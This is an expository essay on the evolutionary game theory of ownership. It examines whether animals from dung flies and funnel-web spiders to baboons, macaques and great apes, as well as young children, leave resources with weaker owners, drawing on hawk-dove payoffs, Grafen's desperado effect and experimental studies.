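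Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, studied which animals start fights and which win them in the tawny dragon, an Australian lizard. They controlled which lizard was the resident and how the two compared in size. Size and residency both affected who won, but residency was the best predictor of which lizard started the fight. Willingness to fight and ability to win can thus depend on different things, and a weak owner's safety depends on the challenger's willingness to fight.

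### When the challenger is larger

Contests between a small owner and a large challenger are more informative because ownership and strength favour different sides. Such contests are common among male yellow dung flies. A male sits on a female's back to guard her while she lays her eggs, and other males try to take her. Maynard Smith and Parker report that most attacks end within seconds in the owner's favour, but some turn into long struggles.

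Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker's *Dung fly struggles* found that the attacker is almost always the larger male, but only 20 to 25 per cent of struggles over a female end in a takeover. The smaller owner usually keeps the female by withstanding an attack, not because its rival holds back. It starts with a firm hold on her, which may help it in the struggle. It also has more to gain on average, because the value of winning depends on how many eggs the female still has to lay. Owners that had been guarding for a long time, and so had fewer eggs left to fertilise, gave up sooner, whereas the attackers' persistence did not vary with the number of eggs.

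Relative size also mattered. The larger the owner was relative to the attacker, the sooner the attacker gave up, and takeovers were more common when the female was large relative to the owner. Small owners on large females were most at risk of a takeover.

An owner that wins at least three quarters of its struggles is not weak in the sense that matters here, however small it is. Its chance of winning, q, is about 0.75 to 0.8 once its grip and persistence are included. In the simple hawk-dove game, attacking such an owner is worthwhile only if the harm from losing is less than a third of V, or less than a quarter if q is 0.8. The frequent struggles therefore suggest that losing does little harm. Dung flies compete mainly by holding out longer, so a loser has wasted time and effort but probably isn't crippled. Under these conditions, the theory gives no reason to expect respect for owners.

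Funnel-web spiders of the species *Agelenopsis aperta* come closer to the contest the theory describes. They fight over webs, and early in a fight they vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in mass. Maynard Smith writes that the smaller spider then retreats, and that researchers could turn a likely loser into a winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back. The weight presumably did not make the spider fight better, so its opponent must have been responding to how heavy it seemed. This fits the earlier point that a weak owner is safest when challengers cannot tell that it is weak.

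In field experiments that Hammerstein and Riechert published in 1988, both ownership and size affected the outcome of contests between these spiders, but owners had the advantage only when the two were close in size. This is the intermediate rule from the previous section, which applies when a small disadvantage leaves the owner's chance of winning above V/(V + C) but a large one does not. Hammerstein and Riechert also compared two populations living under different conditions and found that the spiders' behaviour changed with the payoffs, so the size disadvantage an owner can overcome may differ between populations.

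Some other animals show the same pattern as the spiders. Kokko and colleagues compiled experiments and observations that examined both ownership and fighting ability, and they list fourteen species, from hermit crabs to red squirrels, in which owners win only when the size difference is small.

Wasps of the genus *Goniozus* show a weaker version of the pattern. Females lay eggs on the body of another insect, the host, and fight one another for it. In staged contests between females of *Goniozus nephantidis*, Petersen and Hardy found that both ownership and size affected the outcome. Kokko and colleagues list the study among those in which owners do well against opponents of similar size. They also warn that the host may be worth more to the owner, in which case this advantage would not be due to ownership alone.

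A related species, *Goniozus legneri*, had seemed to be a rare example of the reverse rule, in which intruders take hosts from their owners. *The elusive paradox* re-examined it, taking into account each female's body size and the host's value to her, which depends on how far the owner's brood has developed. The wasps' attacks showed only weak respect for ownership, and if intruders are this ready to attack, ownership offers a small female little protection. Both body size and host value influenced who won, and the outcomes generally followed common sense, with little sign of a rule in favour of intruders.

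### The best candidates for respect without strength

None of these species shows a much weaker owner keeping a resource because challengers respect ownership. The strongest candidates are elsewhere in the compilation by Kokko and colleagues. In the dart-poison frog *Dendrobates pumilio*, for example, intruders may not challenge an owner at all, and Baugh and Forester found an effect of ownership but none of fighting ability. The compilation lists the same result for two salamanders, two damselflies and one wasp, the tarantula hawk *Hemipepsis ustulata*.

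A pure convention would produce such results, but they do not necessarily involve weak owners. Researchers usually measure fighting ability by body size. If size has no effect on who wins, a small owner may be able to defend itself, so its keeping the resource does not show that challengers held back. The opponents may also have been too similar in size for an effect to show. A convincing case needs an owner that would clearly lose a fight and a challenger that can tell this, wants the resource and still leaves it alone.

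In their 2023 survey of the field, Leimar and McNamara think that owners usually win because they are better fighters or more motivated. This is a generalisation, so it allows for exceptional species. But the clearest evidence on large differences in size comes from the funnel-web spider and the thirteen other species like it, in which the owner's advantage disappears when the challenger is much larger.

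## Animals without territories: challengers with little to lose

A speckled wood butterfly that gives way to an owner can expect to find another sunspot soon, but many territorial animals have no such prospect. In a species that can breed only on territories, where owners stay for years and vacancies hardly ever arise, an animal that respects ownership will probably die without offspring. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that such an animal should attack owners even when it will probably lose.

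Maynard Smith and Parker treated V and C as fixed. Grafen accepted their reasoning but pointed out that both depend on what the rest of the population does. Respect for owners raises V and lowers C, and both changes make respect harder to sustain.

### How respect changes the stakes

Grafen measures payoffs by the number of offspring an animal can still expect. Let T be that number for an animal that holds a territory, and F the number for one that retreats and stays landless (a "floater"). Winning a territory is then worth V = T − F. If losing a fight is fatal, the loser gives up the F offspring it could have expected by retreating, so C = F.

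Suppose territories change hands often. An owner may soon be landless, and a landless animal may soon own a territory, so their prospects are similar, say T = 6 for the owner and F = 4 for the landless animal. Then V = 2 and C = 4, and attacking an equally strong owner that fights back is worth −1. Animals that respect ownership do better, so respect spreads. But once everyone respects owners, an owner keeps its territory for life, and a landless animal breeds only if it finds a vacancy. If T is now 10 and F is 1, then V = 9 and C = 1, and the same attack is worth 4. If there are no vacancies, F is 0, and a landless animal has no breeding prospects to lose, even if losing the fight means certain death.

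The argument needs three conditions: territories last for some time, animals cannot reproduce without one, and vacancies are rare. Small departures from them change the result only slightly. Speckled woods probably violate all three, so Grafen allowed that they might follow the bourgeois strategy. (Males of this species did become bolder after losing a contest in the experiment described in *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, which suggests something like Grafen's effect as a possible explanation.)

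In the basic game, the cost of injury, C, is enough to restrain challengers, whether or not they expect to own anything later. But under Grafen's definition, C for a fatal injury is the future offspring the animal loses. Where only owners breed, an animal that will never own anything has no future offspring to lose, so the risk of fatal injury restrains challengers only if they might become owners later.

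*Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* concludes instead that respect for possession survives however rare ownership is, provided each individual has some chance of owning something. But its model fixes the value of the resource (V) and the harm from losing a fight (C), so scarcity changes only how often an individual is an owner or a challenger, and a challenger still does better to give way. Fixing V and C is reasonable if landless individuals have other ways to reproduce, but not if all their future reproduction depends on the disputed resource.

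The next table shows how scarcity affects owners when T is 10. The last column is the threshold derived earlier, V/(V + C), which here equals 1 − F/T.

| Offspring a landless animal can expect (F) | V | C | Chance of winning the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | more than 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | more than 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | more than 0.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | none is high enough |

Most of the earlier examples of weak but safe owners used V = 1 and C = 9, the values in the first row, where the challenger does nearly as well without the territory as with it. In the third row, even an owner that would win eight fights in ten is not safe. Such owners have to fight because, as Grafen noted, they cannot keep intruders away just by showing that they would probably win.

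An owner that flees becomes landless itself, so scarcity also gives owners more reason to fight. An owner gains by fighting back if its chance of winning exceeds C/(V + C), which here is F/T. In the first row this is 0.9, so a weak owner's threat to fight is not believable. In the third row, where territories are scarcer, it is 0.1, so even an owner with a 15 per cent chance of winning would fight back. Its threat is believable, but too small to deter the challenger, which attacks anyway.

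Fatal fights in nature fit this reasoning. Leimar and McNamara conclude that dangerous fighting evolves when winning is worth a lot compared with what the loser could still achieve. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure one another more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* gives a condition under which even relatives can fight to the death: the value of the future, divided by the value of the present contest, must be less than 1 − r, where r is the relatedness of the opponents. For full siblings in most animals r is one half, so the future must be worth less than half as much as the contest. These contests need not involve an established owner, so they are evidence about having little to lose, and only indirectly about ownership.

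By the same logic, ownership can still settle disputes when little is at stake. Maynard Smith had cited male lions, which respect one another's possession of females in heat. Grafen replied that a single fight decides access to only one female, so a lion that gives way loses only a small part of its expected lifetime reproductive success. A weak owner's minor possessions may therefore be safer than its territory.

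### Rules that create permanent losers

Grafen extended the argument from ownership to other differences between contestants. A difference is "divisive" if respecting it creates a class of individuals that, from some point in their lives, will always be on the losing side. These individuals have no reason to follow the rule, and their readiness to fight makes the rule unstable. Grafen called this the "desperado effect".

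Adult size is divisive. If the larger animal always wins and only winners breed, the smallest adult can never breed by following the rule, because it has stopped growing. Age is not divisive if the older animal wins. A young animal that loses now will be old one day, and if it died in a fight it would lose the offspring it can expect then. A rule that favoured the young would be divisive, because an old animal cannot become young again.

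A custom of deferring to age could protect an old, weakened animal, as long as it can still injure a young challenger with good prospects. Deference to owners is less secure where animals without territories have little hope of gaining one.

### Why owners may seem more respected than they are

Field workers see many landless animals retreat from owners, even though these animals have good reason to fight. Grafen suggested that in most of these encounters the animal is looking for a vacancy or testing the owner, rather than trying to take the territory. To find a vacancy, it has to provoke owners into showing themselves, and it leaves when they do. It may also test several owners before deciding which one to fight. An observer will then record many retreats and one serious fight, although all of them are part of a single plan that ends in an all-out attack on the weakest owner.

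The average rate at which intruders withdraw can hide what happens to weak owners. Suppose a landless animal visits twenty territories, withdraws from nineteen and fights for the one with the weakest owner. Owners go unchallenged in 95 per cent of encounters, but the owner that most needs the convention gets no benefit from it. Grafen therefore distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners, which in this account are mostly the bigger and better fighters.

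### When fighting reduces the number of rivals

Grafen showed that full respect for ownership can undermine itself but did not work out in detail what would replace it. The basic game is of limited help because in it every animal is an owner as often as a challenger. Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, warn that ignoring the actual proportions of owners and challengers can lead to false predictions. In the model by Kokko and colleagues, births, deaths and fights determine those proportions.

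An owner in this model produces one offspring per unit of time, and every newborn starts out landless. When an owner dies of causes other than fighting, the nearest landless animal takes over the territory. Landless animals also visit occupied territories, where owner and visitor each choose whether to risk a fight. If only one of them does, it gets the territory. If both do, they fight, and each is equally likely to win.

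Four numbers are fixed:

- the death rate of owners from causes other than fighting;
- the same death rate for landless animals;
- the number of occupied territories a landless animal visits per unit of time;
- the chance that losing a fight is fatal.

The number of landless animals, the total death rates and the supply of vacancies all depend on how the population behaves. There are four possible stable outcomes.

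| Outcome | Owners | Challengers | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full respect | Always defend | Never attack | Owners often die of other causes; fights are dangerous |
| Partial respect | Always defend | Sometimes attack | Intermediate conditions; attacks become rarer as fights become more dangerous, visits more frequent and owners' deaths more common |
| No respect | Always defend | Always attack | Owners live long, landless animals die young and visit few territories; fights are fairly safe |
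| Owners always yield | Never defend | Always take over | Owners often die, landless animals seldom do and visit many territories; fights are dangerous |

The anti-bourgeois strategy is stable wherever full or partial respect for ownership is stable, but populations that begin by fighting rarely reach it. They did so in ten of 1,000 random cases, and in those ten the owners' death rate from other causes was on average 44 times that of landless animals.

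Full respect is stable only if m > 1/(1 + d), where m is the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting and d is the chance that losing a fight is fatal. Without fights, an owner leaves 1/m offspring on average, and in a stable population only one of them can replace it, so m is also a young animal's chance of ever getting a territory by waiting. For full respect to be stable, more than half of all young must be able to get a territory by waiting, even if every lost fight is fatal. If half of lost fights are fatal, the share must be more than two thirds.

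This affects how much we can learn about nature from the random cases. Kokko and colleagues drew the death rates evenly from 0 to 1, so in about half of the cases owners would leave fewer than two offspring each even without fighting. Grafen was mainly concerned with animals that hold territories for a long time. If such owners leave two or more offspring on average, challengers in the model respect their ownership only partially, if at all.

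Partial respect can also be dangerous for owners. Suppose owners and landless animals both die at a rate of 0.1 from other causes, a landless animal visits five territories per unit of time, and every lost fight is fatal. If nobody attacked, there would be nine landless animals per territory and only one in ten would ever get a territory, so attacking would be better than waiting. The equations of Kokko and colleagues give a stable outcome in which challengers attack in 16 per cent of encounters. The fights kill so many animals that only one landless animal per territory remains, which makes waiting as good as attacking. Owners keep their territories in 92 per cent of encounters, but visits are so frequent that four owners in five eventually die in a fight. The average owner leaves two offspring, compared with ten if nobody attacked.

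Under partial respect, V and C are always equal, because otherwise challengers would do better by always attacking or always waiting. The threshold V/(V + C) is then one half, so a challenger that could see each owner's strength would gain by attacking every owner weaker than itself. In a population without respect, V is greater than C, so such a challenger would also gain by attacking some stronger owners.

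Challengers are more cautious when strong animals accumulate as owners, but the effect is small. In one example, where 35 per cent of lost fights were fatal, challengers attacked in every encounter when strength did not affect the outcome, and in 78 per cent of encounters when the stronger animal always won. Weak owners also benefit from this caution because challengers cannot tell them from strong ones.

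Owners in the model never do better by sometimes giving up. When fighting is more common, fewer landless animals survive to challenge owners, so a territory becomes more valuable and more worth defending. This result depends on challengers wanting to drive the owner out. In the *Facing the crowd* model, landless animals instead join the owner as subordinates, and owners defend less as the number of landless animals grows. A weak owner may lose less by letting a challenger stay than by fighting it, and staying may also give the challenger something to lose.

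### Retaliation needs something to take

An owner can also respond to a theft by taking something from the thief. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* proposes a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation, in which individuals leave each other's holdings alone because of this threat. Between equally strong parties, the strategy is stable only if their holdings are not too unequal.

A likely reason is that retaliation works only against a party that has something to take. If one squirrel has ten nuts stored and its neighbour has nine, each would risk its own store by raiding the other's. If the neighbour has none, it can raid without risking any nuts of its own. A weak owner facing a rich challenger cannot retaliate either, because although the challenger has plenty to take, the owner is unable to take it.

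Retaliation can deter thieves even if it recovers nothing. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models owners that differ in how willing they are to attack, and thieves that can learn which owners are dangerous. Selection favours thieves that avoid dangerous owners. This makes aggression more worthwhile for owners, which favours still more cautious thieves. The process can maintain ownership even when defence directly prevents little or no theft, but it requires that the owner can hurt the thief and that the thief has something to lose by being hurt.

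### Strong challengers and desperate ones

Strength and desperation both make a challenger more likely to attack, but strength does so by lowering the owner's chance of winning, q, while desperation raises the challenger's V and lowers its C. For example, a well-off challenger might expect nine offspring if it retreats, and a desperate one only one. Either can expect ten if it wins. As before, losing is fatal and the owner fights back.

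| Owner's chance of winning (q) | Value of attacking, well-off challenger | Value of attacking, desperate challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 4 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 |

The well-off challenger leaves even the owner with q = 0.15 alone, because the gain is too small to risk what it already has. The desperate challenger attacks all three owners. Even a well-off challenger would attack a helpless owner, though, since doing so carries no risk. The well-off challenger gains only 1 here, but it would gain far more if a second territory were worth as much as the first.

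A challenger's wealth matters again if someone else protects the owner. Suppose that a helpless owner has an ally that catches and kills some takers. A taker that escapes can expect ten offspring, and one that the ally catches can expect none. The ally must catch more than one taker in ten to deter a well-off challenger, which can expect nine offspring if it leaves the owner alone. It must catch more than nine in ten to deter a desperate challenger, which can otherwise expect only one offspring. An outside cost, K, that is large enough to restrain well-off challengers may therefore have little effect on those without territories.

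Strong animals tend to win territories, so many of the challengers with little to lose are weak, which gives weak owners some relief. But in Kokko and colleagues' main example, nearly half of the animals without territories are strong. These animals have a good chance of winning and little to lose, so an owner they can recognise as weak has almost no protection against them.

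## Baboons and macaques: what high-ranking animals leave to low-ranking ones

Monkeys that live in groups recognize one another, and each knows which of its companions give way to it, so a weak owner cannot rely on being mistaken for a strong one. If a dominant monkey wants something but leaves it with an owner it knows it could beat, the reason must be something other than the owner's fighting strength. Researchers have looked for such restraint since the 1970s, first in contests over females and later over food.

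### Male baboons and another male's female

An adult male hamadryas baboon keeps one or more females permanently, herds them and mates with no others. Several hundred animals may sleep on the same cliff, so males meet one another's females every day. Yet *Property in Non-human Primates* (Brosnan, 2011) reports that males do not try to mate with these females or claim them.

Male baboons that leave another male's females alone are still interested in them. When the primatologist Hans Kummer removed a male from a wild troop, other males took over his females, and when the male returned, he and the new owners fought over them. Maynard Smith and Parker compare this with Gilbert's experiment on swallowtails, in which two butterflies that had each held the same hilltop also fought.

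Kummer then tested the males in an enclosure. He put one male with an unfamiliar female and gave them 15 minutes to form a bond while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, that male avoided conflict, and the first kept the female. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles, using a different female, and again the male who was with the female first kept her.

Because each male gave way once, a difference in strength cannot explain both results. The better fighter, whichever he was, held back when he was the challenger. But the males may have been closely matched. With V = 1 and C = 9, the risk of injury alone would deter both males in any pair where the weaker could win more than one fight in ten.

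Maynard Smith and Parker considered this a clear case of an almost uncorrelated asymmetry. Their one reservation was that the owner might have slightly more to gain because he had already spent energy winning the female over. That energy is gone whether or not he keeps her, so it matters only if he would have to spend it again on another female. A more serious problem is that the female may come to prefer the first male during the 15 minutes before the second comes in.

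Kummer and a colleague examined this possibility in a 1980 study of a colony of six males and six females. They first ran choice tests to score each animal's preference for each member of the opposite sex. They then put together an owner, his female and a rival, and measured how much the rival respected the pair. Neither male's preference for the female was related to the rival's restraint. But rivals of middle and low rank held back more when the female more strongly preferred her owner. The two highest-ranking males did not follow this pattern.

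The rival's own preference had no effect, which is surprising because a female he likes more should have a higher V for him. The researchers' explanation was that her value depends on whether the rival can keep her. A female who prefers her previous partner needs a lot of herding and may go back to him. If she does not like her owner, an attack may free her from his herding long enough for her to choose the rival.

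The female's preference is thus a source of K. K applies only if the rival wins, so it reduces the value of winning. Suppose that V = 1 and C = 9, that the female would return to her owner one time in four, and that herding her would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.3. Winning is then worth 0.45 instead of 1, and the chance of winning that the owner needs to deter the rival falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. But an owner who could not fight at all would still lose her, because the rival would gain 0.45 by taking her.

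Kummer later considered a simpler explanation, according to *Discussion of Kummer's (1995) book on the hamadryas baboon*, a blog post that quotes the book at length. Rivals may have noticed only that an owner acts with more determination when his female prefers him. Her preference would then deter rivals through q, their estimate of how likely the owner is to fight, and not through K. The correlations from 1980 fit both explanations.

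Grafen's argument about animals with little to lose raises the question of why males without females hold back at all, when a female could bear them offspring for years. They may hold back partly because a young male can also obtain a female by attaching himself to a juvenile, carrying her over difficult ground and waiting for her to mature. A male who gives way therefore still has some prospect of breeding, which lowers the value of winning a fight (V) and raises the cost of losing one (C).

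The restraint has limits in the wild. According to the same post, males sometimes steal females in the confusion of fights between clans, and a male who grows too old to control his females loses them to others, despite having held them for a long time. By then he no longer has sharp canine teeth.

### Food and other objects

Contests over food rule out the female's preference as an explanation for why rivals respect ownership. Sigg and Falett tested hamadryas baboons with food and other objects in 1985. Brosnan reports that in this species an owner only needs to be near an object for others to respect the owner's possession of it, and that in some cases the memory of earlier possession may be enough. Brosnan suggests that this broad sense of possession evolved because a male's most valuable possessions, his females, are usually nearby but not in his grasp.

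The effect of memory is the best sign in these experiments that the animals respect ownership. An owner that is no longer beside an object cannot grab it and run, so its ability to escape would not explain why others leave the object alone. But a former owner that is still around might come back and fight, so the risk of injury could still explain their restraint. A convincing test would use an owner that the challenger has regularly beaten and that cannot reach the object first.

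Wild hamadryas baboons show much less restraint over meat. In most of the hunts that Kummer described, an adult male stole the prey from the animal that had it. A carcass is presumably worth more to a baboon than the items in the experiments, and a higher V raises the strength an owner needs to keep an item. Adult males are also the strongest members of the group, so many of the animals they robbed probably had little chance of winning a fight.

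### A tube the owner could carry away

Macaques seem unlikely to respect weak owners. *Short-Term Reciprocity in Macaque's Social Decision-Making* describes dominant animals in the stricter macaque societies as having a "right of preemption" over what subordinates hold. In many species, high-ranking animals get more or better food. *Dominance style predicts differences in food retrieval strategies* notes that subordinates may avoid collecting food where a dominant can see them. They would have less need to do this if others respected their possession of it.

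Kummer and Marina Cords nevertheless found restraint in long-tailed macaques, in experiments published in 1991. They tested the macaques in pairs and gave the subordinate animal a tube of raisins. They varied one cue at a time, including whether the subordinate could move the tube and whether it was holding the tube or only near it.

Tying the tube to the floor is the most informative change, because the possible explanations for a dominant's restraint make different predictions about it.

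| Why a dominant might leave the tube | Quantity involved | Should it still hold back if the tube is tied down? |
|---|---|---|
| It respects whoever holds the tube | None; holding is only a label | Yes |
| The owner might injure it | q and C | Yes |
| Allies might help the owner, or a useful relationship might suffer | K | Yes |
| The raisins are not worth a struggle | V | Yes |
| The owner would run off with the tube | The chance that an attempt to take it fails | No |

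Dominant animals left the tube to a subordinate only when the subordinate was close to it and had shown that it could carry the tube away. Brosnan reports that when the tube was tied to the floor, the dominant usually took it, even though the subordinate was holding it. The same happened when the tube had a long string attached that trailed beyond the subordinate's immediate surroundings.

The tied tube held the same raisins as the movable one, and the subordinate could bite and scream just as hard. The dominant still took it, so V must have exceeded the expected cost of injury plus any K. These costs alone therefore cannot explain why the same animals didn't take a movable tube. The subordinate's ability to escape with it probably made the difference.

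The result with the tied tube is also compatible with the macaques following a convention of respecting whatever another animal can carry. The result with the string makes this less likely, because the subordinate could presumably still carry the tube, but the dominant now had something to grab. A defender of the convention could reply that the loose end of the string did not count as part of what the subordinate possessed. This reading seems strained, but an experiment with a string too weak to pull the tube would test it directly.

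Escape can protect an owner that has no chance of winning a fight. Let s be the chance that it gets away with the object, and c the effort that the challenger wastes on a failed chase. If the challenger runs no risk of injury, trying to take the object is worth

(1 − s)V − sc.

The challenger therefore does better to hold back if s > V/(V + c). This is the earlier threshold, with escape replacing victory and wasted effort replacing injury. If the object is worth nine times the effort of a failed chase, the owner's chance of escape must be above 90%. If it is worth only as much as that effort, the chance must be above 50%. The object's value therefore matters, although it cannot explain the result alone. A dominant animal may ignore a handful of raisins if it would have to chase the owner for them, but take them if the owner cannot carry them away.

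A macaque that could run off with the tube kept it because the dominant animal would have had trouble taking it, so this restraint is not respect for ownership in the sense used here. The trials with a tied tube are a better test. In those, the challenger wanted the raisins, could get them and knew the owner was weaker, and the owner usually lost the tube.

### Whether the owner is paying attention

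Rhesus monkeys also respond to signs that an owner can defend what it holds. *Recognizing and respecting claims over resources in free-ranging rhesus monkeys, Macaca mulatta* (Russ, Comins and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which monkeys could choose between two pieces of food while a competitor, apparently a human experimenter, had a claim on one of them. The researchers varied the competitor's physical contact with the food, distance from it and attention to it.

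The monkeys respected the competitor's claim when the competitor was touching the food. They still respected it after the competitor had let go for a time, as long as the competitor stayed near and kept paying attention. But they did not respect the claim when the competitor was touching the food while paying attention to something else. When the competitor was touching one piece but close to the other, the monkeys chose between the two at random.

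If monkeys respected physical possession itself, it should not have mattered whether the owner was paying attention. It would matter if they were judging whether they could take the food, because looking away lowers q, the chance that the owner will pull the food out of reach.

The experiment provides less evidence about restraint towards weak owners, because the owner was a human, who is much stronger than a rhesus monkey. V was also small, because a monkey that respected the human's claim could eat the other piece of food instead.

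Ogunneye, Muñoz and Rosati studied possession between the monkeys themselves in *Origins of possession behaviors in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a poster presented at a University of Michigan student research symposium in April 2026. They tested 53 adults from the semi-free-ranging groups on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. They expected signs of social status, such as being male, to predict how well a monkey could establish possession but not whether it respected another monkey's possession.

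The first study took place within the monkeys' normal social groups. Males and females were about equally likely to gain exclusive possession of a valuable resource, but males kept it for longer. When males lost possession, another monkey had displaced them in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for females. Females gave up the resource voluntarily as often as other monkeys displaced them. Possession was far from secure for either sex, but it is unclear from these figures whether the monkeys that took over were stronger.

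In the second study, each monkey had an opportunity to interfere with a partner's possession. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, sex affected respect for possession. Males were generally less likely than females to respect it, and monkeys overall respected male partners more often than female ones. Male rhesus monkeys are larger than females, so this pattern would be expected if monkeys take more readily from owners that are less able to resist. However, sex is only a rough guide to strength, and comparing owners of known rank would be more informative. A monkey's ability to establish possession was not clearly related to its tendency to respect that of others.

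The monkeys of Cayo Santiago may also be unusually tolerant. Camille Testard, who studies them, told Discover Magazine that the monkeys had become less aggressive since Hurricane Maria and now formed larger groups (*Monkeys in Puerto Rico Became Kinder to Each Other After Hurricane Maria*). If less tolerant populations show less restraint, the results from the island overstate how safe a weak owner is elsewhere.

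### Allies and relationships

A subordinate monkey may be able to call for help, which would add a K to what a robber stands to lose. Kummer and Cords found that dominants were more likely to challenge older owners, which scream less and so attract less support. They took this as evidence that other monkeys help to uphold possession. But an old macaque may also be easier to rob because it is slower or weaker, even if no other monkey would have helped it. A stronger test would compare the same owner with its allies present and absent. Ravens provide more direct evidence of outside enforcement, since Brosnan reports that uninvolved birds attack those that steal from others.

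Help from allies could also explain part of the effect of a movable tube. A chase takes longer and attracts more attention than pulling a tied tube out of another animal's hands, so it gives allies more time to interfere. The tube experiments do not rule this out, but they do show that whatever K the dominant expected for a quick theft was too small to stop it.

Brosnan mentions another possible source of K, proposed by the primatologist Frans de Waal. High-ranking animals may leave a subordinate's possessions alone to keep that animal as a grooming or mating partner. The loss of a partner does not depend on the subordinate's strength, so the risk of it could protect even a helpless owner, but only if the challenger values the owner's company more than the possession.

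Observations of wild Guinea baboons in Senegal are consistent with this idea. Researchers recorded 320 meat transfers after 109 hunts between 2014 and 2023, according to Discover Magazine's *Guinea Baboons Share Meat to Family and Friends*. The Leibniz Association's *Guinea baboons share meat according to fixed social rules* reports that baboons took meat from others without conflict almost only within the closest social units, each made up of a male, his females and their young. Stealing and scavenging were more common where relationships were weaker, according to Discover Wildlife.

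A baboon that robs a close companion may damage a relationship it needs (K). But it can also expect to get some of the companion's meat without stealing it, so it gains less from theft (a lower V). Either could explain the pattern. Many of the peaceful transfers also involved no restraint, because the first baboon had finished eating before another took its place.

Brosnan points out that animals without language cannot report a theft to others who did not see it. A subordinate's allies can therefore deter a thief only if they are close enough to witness the theft, and a dominant monkey that finds the owner alone has no reason to fear them.

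## Great apes, children and adults in experiments on possession

In the baboon and macaque experiments, the owner could bite, scream or run off with the food, so a rival that held back may only have been avoiding trouble. In *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020) removed these possibilities by putting two apes in separate rooms with a food machine between them. For part of the time, one ape could take everything while the other could only wait. They then gave four-year-old children nearly the same test.

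### Food that the partner had earned

The apes were eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. They formed eight chimpanzee pairs and six bonobo pairs, and all but one ape took part twice, with different partners. Both members of a pair came from the same social group, and their keepers had judged one of them to be dominant.

Each ape used a stick to push two pieces of food along transparent tubes until they dropped onto sliding trays between the rooms. One ape's food came in blue paper and the other's in red. Once the researchers removed the barriers, either ape could pull any of the four pieces to its own side. In half of the sessions, both apes got access at once. In the other half, one had to wait 45 seconds, and the two took turns waiting.

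Chimpanzees with the head start took all four pieces in 95 per cent of trials, and bonobos did so in 85 per cent. The apes did not favour their own food even when both apes had access at once. Food they had worked for themselves made up about 54 per cent of what the chimpanzees pulled over and about 42 per cent of what the bonobos pulled over. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

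The 28 children, who attended kindergartens in a city in eastern Germany, worked in 14 same-sex pairs. They pushed small containers of gummy bears along the tubes. The containers were marked with green dots for one child and blue for the other. A child with the head start took everything in only 4 per cent of trials. In both versions of the test, more than 90 per cent of the containers that children pulled over were their own. They took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, and gave it back in 18 of those.

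The apes behaved as the theory predicts for helpless owners. A waiting ape could neither defend its food nor injure the taker, so taking was worth V − K, where V is two extra pieces of food and K is any loss from other sources. The apes also had nothing to gain from respecting each other's food. An ape that took everything on its own turn and lost everything on its partner's averaged two pieces per trial, the same as if both had left the other's food alone. An ape that left its partner's food alone while its partner took everything would have averaged only one.

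The same arithmetic applied to the children. A child who began to take everything would have ended up no worse off even if the partner did the same in return, so the threat of losing gummy bears later cannot explain the children's restraint. They must have cared about something other than how many gummy bears they got.

Dominance had no detectable effect in either species. High-ranking apes lost their food about as readily as low-ranking ones. The two apes in each pair lived in the same group, so a dominant victim could have taken revenge, and chimpanzees are known to punish those who steal from them. If the apes expected revenge, that was not enough to stop them from taking the food. Among the children, the dominant partner's gummy bears were no safer than the other child's. Kanngiesser and colleagues had measured the children's dominance by seeing which child got hold of a new toy and by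 asking the teachers. With only 14 pairs of each kind, they could have missed a modest effect, and classmates of the same age rarely differ in strength as much as a large spider and a small one.

One reason for caution about the comparison is that the bourgeois strategy requires a sign of possession that both parties recognise, and the apes had only the colour of the paper and their memory of who had pushed which piece. Apes that ignored these signs might still respect food that a weaker companion is holding. The experiment shows that they do not respect a claim based on work once the worker has lost physical control.

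The second is that the children were less alone. They sat in one room, could talk and protest, and had an adult with them, although she turned her back while they chose. A child who took a classmate's sweets risked a complaint, a scolding or a spoiled friendship, all of which count as K. The apes also shared a group with their partners, but no ape could report a theft to a keeper.

The children may have been dividing the sweets fairly rather than respecting ownership, since each had earned two of the four. Kanngiesser and colleagues think this unlikely, because about 60 per cent of what the children said about the task referred to ownership ("mine", "yours") and at most 1 per cent to fairness. The children also took the containers in their own colour, although any two would have given them an equal share. Letting one child earn three sweets and the other child only one, as the researchers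 suggest, would settle the question.

Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that children may respect such claims when apes do not because ownership depends on third parties who punish those who violate it. Human adults in many societies punish wrongs done to others, and preschool children object when someone takes another person's property. There is no conclusive evidence that apes do either. On this explanation, children leave a helpless child's sweets alone because they expect other people to take that child's side.

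### Whether a smaller child keeps the toy

Children begin to dispute possession well before they can understand punishment by third parties. Blake and Harris (2009) summarise the observations. Six-month-old infants do not fight over toys, but when two of them touch the same toy, the one who had it first tends to keep it. By nine months, infants protest when another child takes something from them. Between 18 months and seven years, the child who holds a toy at the start of a dispute usually wins it.

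A child who already has a firm grip on a toy has an advantage in any tug-of-war, so winning a dispute does not by itself show that the other child respected their possession. According to Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012), a 1982 study by Bakeman and Brownlee found that three-year-olds gave up a toy more readily to a child who had been playing with it earlier than to other children. Grip cannot explain this result, because the child who gave way was holding the toy.

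The tendency to return toys to earlier users does not show that prior possession also outweighs dominance. Children might nearly always return toys to strong earlier users, but return them to weak ones no more often than to anyone else. On average, earlier users would still get toys back more often than other children. To rule this out, an observer has to look separately at disputes in which the earlier user was the weaker child.

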